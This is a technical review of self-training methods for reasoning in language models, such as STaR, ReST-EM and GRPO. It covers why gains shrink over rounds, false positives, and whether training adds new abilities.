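A method that works better on larger models is more promising than one that stops working as models improve. Four months earlier, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had found in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that rejection-sampling fine-tuning helped less as models improved. This method amounts to one round of ReST-EM with human solutions added. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model on GSM8K's human solutions, sampled 100 solutions per question from it, and discarded those with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation. From the rest they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, then trained the pretrained model on these and the human solutions.

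| Model | Human solutions only | With its own solutions added | Correct per question | Distinct per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced more correct solutions than the smaller ones, but training on them did not improve it. Most were duplicates, and Yuan and colleagues thought the model had memorised the human solutions during the first fine-tuning. The variety of solutions mattered more than their number. Keeping the duplicates gave about the same accuracy as removing them, while adding solutions sampled from the smaller models raised LLaMA-33B to 57.9%.

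Singh and colleagues reported the opposite trend. On MATH, PaLM 2-S gained 5.94 points and PaLM 2-L gained 6.34. On APPS, the smaller PaLM 2-S* gained 5.6 points and PaLM 2-L gained 6.4. With a single run each, differences of 0.4 and 0.8 points are weak evidence that larger models gain more. The results are better evidence that the gains don't disappear with size, especially as PaLM 2-L started from a higher score. The contrast with LLaMA-33B may be due to the harder problems, or to the different starting point, because PaLM 2 had not first trained on human solutions to the questions it was sampling.

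### Are the model's solutions better than human ones?

In the main experiments, models trained with ReST-EM clearly outperformed models trained on human solutions, especially with PaLM 2-L. The comparison was uneven, since the human data usually had one solution per problem and the model could supply up to ten. The team therefore ran a matched test on MATH, using the roughly 5,000 questions for which the model had found at least one correct solution. They trained one model on the human solution to each question and another on one randomly chosen model-written solution. The model trained on model-written solutions still did better. Using several solutions per question and three rounds increased the lead.

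This is the best evidence for the paper's title, but the choice of questions favoured the model. It left out about 2,500 questions that the model had failed to solve, where it could learn the most from a human solution. The result shows that a model learns more from its own correct solution than from a person's when it can already find one, but not that it can do without people's solutions to harder problems.

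Singh and colleagues suggest that model-written solutions work better because they are closer to what the model would write anyway. However, similarity does not seem to be the only factor. PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions. Training PaLM 2-S on even one PaLM 2-L solution per question worked better than training it on the human solutions.

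People still supplied the problems, the answers or test cases, and the worked examples in the prompts. Singh and colleagues list the first two among the method's limitations, because someone has to collect problems and provide a reward for every new task, though 1,000 MATH questions were enough for a significant gain in one round. STaR had needed the same kinds of human input. ReST-EM's contribution was to test the approach on harder problems and much larger models, and to compare the resulting solutions directly with human ones.

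### Why did STaR and ReST-EM disagree?

Both methods need correct solutions to problems that the model usually gets wrong. STaR got them by showing the model the answer, a technique called rationalization, and it did worse at higher sampling temperatures. ReST-EM worked well at a temperature of 0.7, one of those that had hurt STaR. In preliminary experiments for ReST-EM, rationalization substantially increased false positives (solutions with a correct answer but wrong reasoning), but the paper gives no figures.

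One possible reason is that the models differed in strength. Suppose a model reasons soundly on some of its samples and guesses on the rest. On a question with five options, a fifth of the guesses will pass the filter. If 20% of all samples are sound, guesses make up about 44% of those that pass, compared with about 5% if 80% are sound. GPT-J was a weak reasoner when STaR began, so extra samples from it may have added a larger share of bad reasoning than extra samples from PaLM 2.

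A model doesn't have to be large to be strong. Koh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 from Llama 3.2 3B, which has half as many parameters as GPT-J. With STaR, the model still reached 71.6% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, compared with 61.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't compare temperatures, but high-temperature sampling evidently doesn't always ruin a small model.

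Zeng and colleagues partly reconcile these findings. They tuned the temperature in each round of training Mistral-7B on mathematics, and the best value rose from 0.5 in the first round to about 1.1 later. The model needed low temperatures early in training to get enough right answers, and higher ones later to keep its solutions varied. A fixed temperature of 1.1, combined with a slightly looser filter, gave 18.2% on MATH, compared with 23.2% at the default temperature of 1.0. Their filter included a reward model that scored each step, so the best temperatures for STaR's simpler filter could differ.

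The task also matters, because a guess at a MATH answer succeeds far less often than a guess on a multiple-choice test. If one guess in a hundred is right, guesses make up about 4% of the passing solutions even for the model with only 20% sound samples. But this can't explain everything, because Zelikman and colleagues saw the damage from high temperatures most clearly in addition, where lucky guesses are also rare. A scratchpad for addition has a fixed format, and varying it may have introduced mistakes.

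STaR and ReST-EM differ less on rationalization than they appear to. Even in STaR, rationalization added little on GSM8K, and ReST-EM used no multiple-choice training questions. Koh and colleagues later turned rationalization off for mathematics because it "meaningfully degrades performance", but kept it for commonsense, science and other reasoning tasks. On three of those tasks, STaR with rationalization and ReST-EM without it scored within a point of each other.

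Training on harder questions may produce more false positives, where the model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. When Koh and colleagues made a model practise more on questions it found difficult, false positives rose by 9% on average, according to GPT-4o's grading. In one example, 24 pieces of junk mail go to a block with six houses. The model misread this as six blocks, divided 24 by 6 and got the correct answer of 4 per house. Rationalization and high-temperature sampling both bring in harder questions, so either could have this effect.

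Neither STaR nor ReST-EM settles the disagreement, because neither team varied the model and the task separately. Researchers still use rationalization, with more safeguards. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes giving a model the answers to questions it couldn't solve, telling it not to mention the hint, and discarding any response that contained the word "hint". In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), the model often justified its answer by noting that the prompt had provided it. The researchers had to write a more detailed prompt and use a second model to remove reasoning that didn't read as independent analysis.

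On-policy self-distillation, a newer relative of rationalization, lets the model attempt the problem without help. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) explains that a second copy of the same model is given extra information, such as a reference solution, and the first copy learns to match its predictions at every token of the unaided attempt. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) ranks the bare final answer, the hint STaR used, as the riskiest information to give the second copy. It also reports that the same information can harm models trained to reason at length while helping models trained to follow instructions.

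## Why did the gains shrink after a few rounds, and do they still?

Of the four papers, only ReST and ReST-EM ran a few rounds. Huang and colleagues ran one, and STaR ran dozens, many of them very short.

| Method | Rounds | How the gains ended |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 16 on addition, 36 on GSM8K (plus 10 with rationalization) | Accuracy levelled off |
| Majority vote (Huang and colleagues) | 1 | The team reported no second round |
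| ReST | 2 at most | The reward model's scores kept rising, but human raters preferred the result of one round |
| ReST-EM | 3 on MATH, 2 on APPS | Most of the gain came in the first round, and APPS test accuracy fell in the second |

A faulty filter explains why ReST's gains ended, and also the collapse that later groups saw when they kept training on majority-vote answers. It doesn't explain why ReST-EM's gains shrank, because ReST-EM checked answers against a key or test cases. Gains have also slowed in later experiments with answer keys.

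### Later experiments with more rounds

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The models first learned from human solutions and then, in each round, from the correct solutions among 50 they sampled per problem. Accuracy generally flattened or dipped slightly after four or five rounds.

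*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reran STaR and ReST-EM on three Qwen2.5 models, using GSM8K and MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model began with about 1,000 worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. For STaR, the team took only the model's most likely solution to each question, apparently without rationalization, while for ReST-EM they sampled ten solutions per question.

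*EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) focused on problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts. It generates reasoning for these problems using a method much like rationalization. The model then practises completing the solution from shorter and shorter pieces of that reasoning, until it starts from the question alone.

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the plain loop on models of several sizes. The table gives accuracy after each round.

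| Experiment | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, average of three models on two tests (Zhong and colleagues) | 62.5% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| ReST-EM, same average (Zhong and colleagues) | 62.5% | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| EvoCoT, Qwen2.5-7B, average of six mathematics tests | 51.2% | 52.2% | 53.5% | 52.9% |
| EvoCoT, Llama3.1-8B, same tests | 19.5% | 20.2% | 20.4% | 19.3% |
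| Plain loop, Qwen3-32B on GSM8K (Liu, Dong and colleagues) | 38.6% | 41.5% | 43.1% | 43.8% |
| Plain loop, Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K (Liu, Dong and colleagues) | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.7% |

ReST-EM's gains fell from 4.7 points to 1.9 and then 0.7. Some of the small declines elsewhere may be noise. For example, one question on the 30-question AIME test changes the EvoCoT average by more than half a point, about as much as Qwen2.5-7B lost in the third round. But when Zhong and colleagues extended training of the smallest model on MedQA to five rounds, accuracy eventually fell with both STaR and ReST-EM.

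Repeated rounds were still worth running. Zhong and colleagues also trained each model for a single round on three times as many samples, repeating a comparison Singh and colleagues had made with PaLM 2-L. The single large round averaged 67.4%, against 69.7% for three ordinary rounds, and three rounds scored higher for every model on both tests. So the second and third rounds produced gains that extra sampling didn't, though the gains shrank each time.

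### One perfect round would be enough

Suppose training were perfect, so that the model reproduced the filtered solutions in exactly the right proportions. Write p_t(y | x) for the probability that the model gives solution y to problem x after t rounds, r(x, y) for the reward of 1 or 0, and A_t(x) for the model's accuracy on the problem. If A_0(x) is above zero, then

p_1(y | x) = p_0(y | x) · r(x, y) / A_0(x), which gives A_1(x) = 1

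p_2(y | x) = p_1(y | x) · r(x, y) / A_1(x) = p_1(y | x)

The first round removes every wrong solution, so the second has none to remove. In the earlier example with two correct solutions, their shares rise from 30% and 10% to 75% and 25% in the first round and then stay there. Restarting from the base model makes no difference because the target is the same.

Liu, Dong and colleagues point out that real models train on a limited number of samples, so they don't jump to 100%. Later rounds can therefore improve the model by correcting what it learned imperfectly in the first round, or by using solutions to problems that it couldn't solve before. The second way depends on generalization, because training on solved problems has to make the model better at unsolved ones.

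Liu, Dong and colleagues derive a guarantee that includes this limit on samples. Leaving out a small correction, it is

next accuracy ≥ 1 − γ − K / √(n · a)

where a is the current accuracy, n is the number of questions in the round, γ is the small share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average, and K is a constant. With one attempt per question, n · a is the number of correct solutions the model can expect to collect. A better model collects more training data, which raises the guarantee for the next round.

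The guaranteed gains soon shrink. With γ = 0.05 and K/√n = 0.1, chosen for illustration, a model that starts at 30% has a guaranteed accuracy of 77% after one round and 84% after two. The third round adds less than half a point. A model that starts below about 1% has no guarantee of improving. These figures are minimums, so actual accuracy could go higher even after the guarantee stops rising.

More data helped in the experiments, as the formula predicts. With 600 questions per round, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 23.5% on GSM8K over three rounds. With 2,400 questions it rose to 30.7%, and with up to 16 attempts at each question it reached 32.9%.

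Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model the slowdown differently. Their loop has no answer key. The model samples several solutions, scores them itself and trains on the best one. The useful signal is the gap G between its ordinary solutions and the ones it selects, measured by how uncertain the model is about each. They assume that this gap drives the improvement and that ordinary solutions improve faster than selected ones, which leads to

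G(t) ≈ G_∞ + (G_0 − G_∞) · e^(−λt)

after t passes over the data, where G_0 is the initial gap and G_∞ is what remains at the end. For one small Llama model the fitted λ was 0.244, which means that the removable part of the gap shrank by about 22% per pass.

The curve fitted ten passes of training well, but many other curves that level off would too. It was also fitted to the language model's uncertainty, which can fall without accuracy rising. The theory behind the curve could still explain why gains slow in methods without an answer key. In that theory, training uses up the difference between what a language model usually writes and what it can recognise as good.

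### Hard problems rarely enter the data

A problem can only contribute to training if at least one sample is correct. If the model solves it with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting a correct solution in 32 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^32

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts is 27.5% when p is 1% and about 3% when p is 0.1%. For a 95% chance, it would need roughly 300 attempts when p is 1% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%. Solving hard problems by sampling more therefore takes a lot of compute, though it takes less if an earlier round has already raised p from 0.1% to 1%.

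Easy problems are overrepresented in the training set. With 32 attempts per problem in each round, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions per round, while one that it solves 1% of the time yields about one every three rounds. ReST-EM's cap of ten solutions per problem reduces this imbalance to about 30 to 1.

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) measured the imbalance over five rounds in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, using Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. Their 7,980 mathematics problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty. The easiest level made up 51.1% of the model's correct solutions, and the hardest was nearly absent. The model attempted each problem four times. With each round, the problems it always solved took up more of the data, and those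 it solved only once took up less.

Extra sampling didn't stop the gains from shrinking. After one round, the model trained with 16 samples per problem was 3.89 points ahead of the one trained with four. After five rounds, it was 0.39 points behind.

Rebalancing the training data across problems helped somewhat. With eight samples per problem, ordinary training raised the model's score from 23.7% to 42.8%. Keeping at most four correct solutions per problem raised the final score to 44.7%, and repeating solutions until every solved problem appeared equally often raised it to 45.7%. The imbalance had evidently lowered the score by a few points, but correcting it didn't restore the rapid gains of the first round.

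Another remedy is to control the order of the problems. Liu, Dong and colleagues compared a fixed mixture with a staged schedule that moved from easy to hard over three rounds. A mostly staged schedule beat the mixture by 17.1 points on one set of arithmetic problems, but the fully staged schedule trailed it by 6.6 points on another, finding the nearest integer to a root. In their theory, moderate steps in difficulty are better because each stage should prepare the model for the next without being too similar to it.

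### False positives and falling variety

An answer key can't remove false positives. In the example with two passing solutions, suppose the first is sound and the second is lucky. The lucky one rises from 10% to 25% in the first round and stays there in every later round.

With perfect training, false positives remain on each problem, but their share of that problem's solutions doesn't grow. Their share of the whole training set can still grow if later rounds add harder problems, where more of the answers that pass are lucky.

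There is little evidence that this build-up happens. Liu, Li and colleagues show how bad reasoning can arise with a problem in which someone starts out juggling three objects and adds two a week for five weeks. The model is given the answer, 13. It calculates 11, then gives 13 as its answer because it must follow the key. The example shows the risk but doesn't measure how it changes from round to round.

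They also found errors in the answer key that the filter uses. Of the GSM8K problems that the model persistently failed, more than 30, or about a tenth, had wrong answers in the key. In one, a man takes pills for 14 days, but the key gives the cost for only one day. More practice should not help a model match that answer, because correct reasoning leads to a different one.

The evidence on variety is stronger. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 solutions per problem after each round and compared their wording, meaning and, in mathematics, equations. Variety fell on all three measures, among both correct and incorrect solutions.

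Limited sampling is one likely cause. Perfect training would keep correct solutions in their original proportions, but a method that the model uses 1% of the time will be missing from 32 samples in almost three rounds out of four. Training on the other solutions then makes that method rarer. If a harder problem needs it, the model has lost a way to make progress in the next round.

### Why AlphaZero could keep going

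ReST-EM used the same 7,500 MATH problems each round, so once the model could solve a problem reliably, more training on it helped little. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, also trained on its own output, but every game produced new positions, and its opponent improved along with it.

AlphaZero also learned from a tree search that grew stronger along with the network. This was a better training signal than a pass-or-fail check, and the fixed-point argument doesn't apply to a signal that improves with the network. The rules of the game determined exactly who had won, so the result couldn't be wrong because of a flawed answer key or an overgenerous reward model.

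Exact checking alone isn't enough to sustain the gains. Polu and colleagues' theorem prover had a perfect proof checker but worked mostly on a fixed set of statements, and it gained only about six points in eight rounds. For ordinary questions, someone has to supply both new problems of the right difficulty and a reliable way to mark the answers.

### What online reinforcement learning changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which made online reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers the leading approach to training reasoning. Its model R1-Zero started from a base model, without first being fine-tuned on written reasoning, and improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024. People still supplied the problems and the means of checking answers.

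Besides training on fresh samples throughout, the method learns from wrong answers, which STaR and ReST-EM threw away. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to one problem and gives each a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If only one solution in a group of eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65, and if seven are correct, each has an advantage of 0.38. The correct solutions' advantages add up to the same total in both cases, whereas simple filtering gives the easier problem seven times as many examples. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

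That deals with much of the crowding by easy problems. But the advantages are also zero if all eight solutions are wrong, so the model still learns nothing from problems it never solves. Liu, Li and colleagues found that after ordinary GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed 8.8% of GSM8K's training problems and 22.0% of MATH's.

Changing the algorithm doesn't guarantee a better result. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GRPO averaged 69.2% on GSM8K and MedQA, slightly below the 69.7% that ReST-EM reached after three rounds from the same starting models. They ran GRPO for only 300 steps, so a longer run might have overtaken ReST-EM. R1-Zero used a far larger model and much more training, so its success can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

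### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

Before DeepSeek-R1, two papers had suggested that bootstrapping mostly brings out what a model can already do. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this sharpening: training shifts probability towards the responses the model itself rates most highly. If those tend to be the best ones, the model improves without learning anything from outside. This account fits majority voting well, but it fits STaR and ReST-EM less well because an answer key brings in information the model may not have.

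Wu and colleagues tested the idea on problems that a model answered incorrectly before bootstrapping and correctly afterwards. When they gave the earlier model up to 64 attempts at each problem, it solved nearly all of them. For CommonsenseQA this means little, because 64 random guesses at a five-option question would almost certainly include the right answer. The results in mathematics and programming are more persuasive.

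Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same with online reinforcement learning. They compared models' pass@k before and after training. The trained models did better at k = 1, but in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning the original models overtook them as k increased. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher at k = 128. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

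Training can improve a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. For example, a model that solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time averages 21% with one attempt at each and nearly 100% with 256. If training changes those rates to 80% and 0%, the average rises to 40% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 256.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The programming results are also unlikely to come from guessing, since a guessed program almost never passes every test. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

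Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia disagreed in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mixture that included logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference model that limits how far training can drift. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it got. The dispute was still going in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicted Yue and colleagues in its title.

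EvoCoT also enabled models to solve some problems they had previously failed, but eight failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so it could produce any solution with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and use numbers of attempts that are feasible in practice. If training raises a model's success rate from one in 100,000 attempts to one in two, the solution was already possible, but for anyone using the model the ability is new. Their results are good evidence that many training runs mainly improve reliability. They don't establish that longer or broader training must do the same, and Yue and colleagues left that question open.

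The slowdown seen with ReST-EM in 2023 still appears when small models train repeatedly on a fixed set of problems, but it was not a limit on language models in general. When FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, came out in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of it. A month later OpenAI reported about 25% for its o3 model, and later models have scored far higher. It is unclear how much of this progress came from bootstrapping, because developers also changed the models' size, their pretraining and the amount of computation used to answer.
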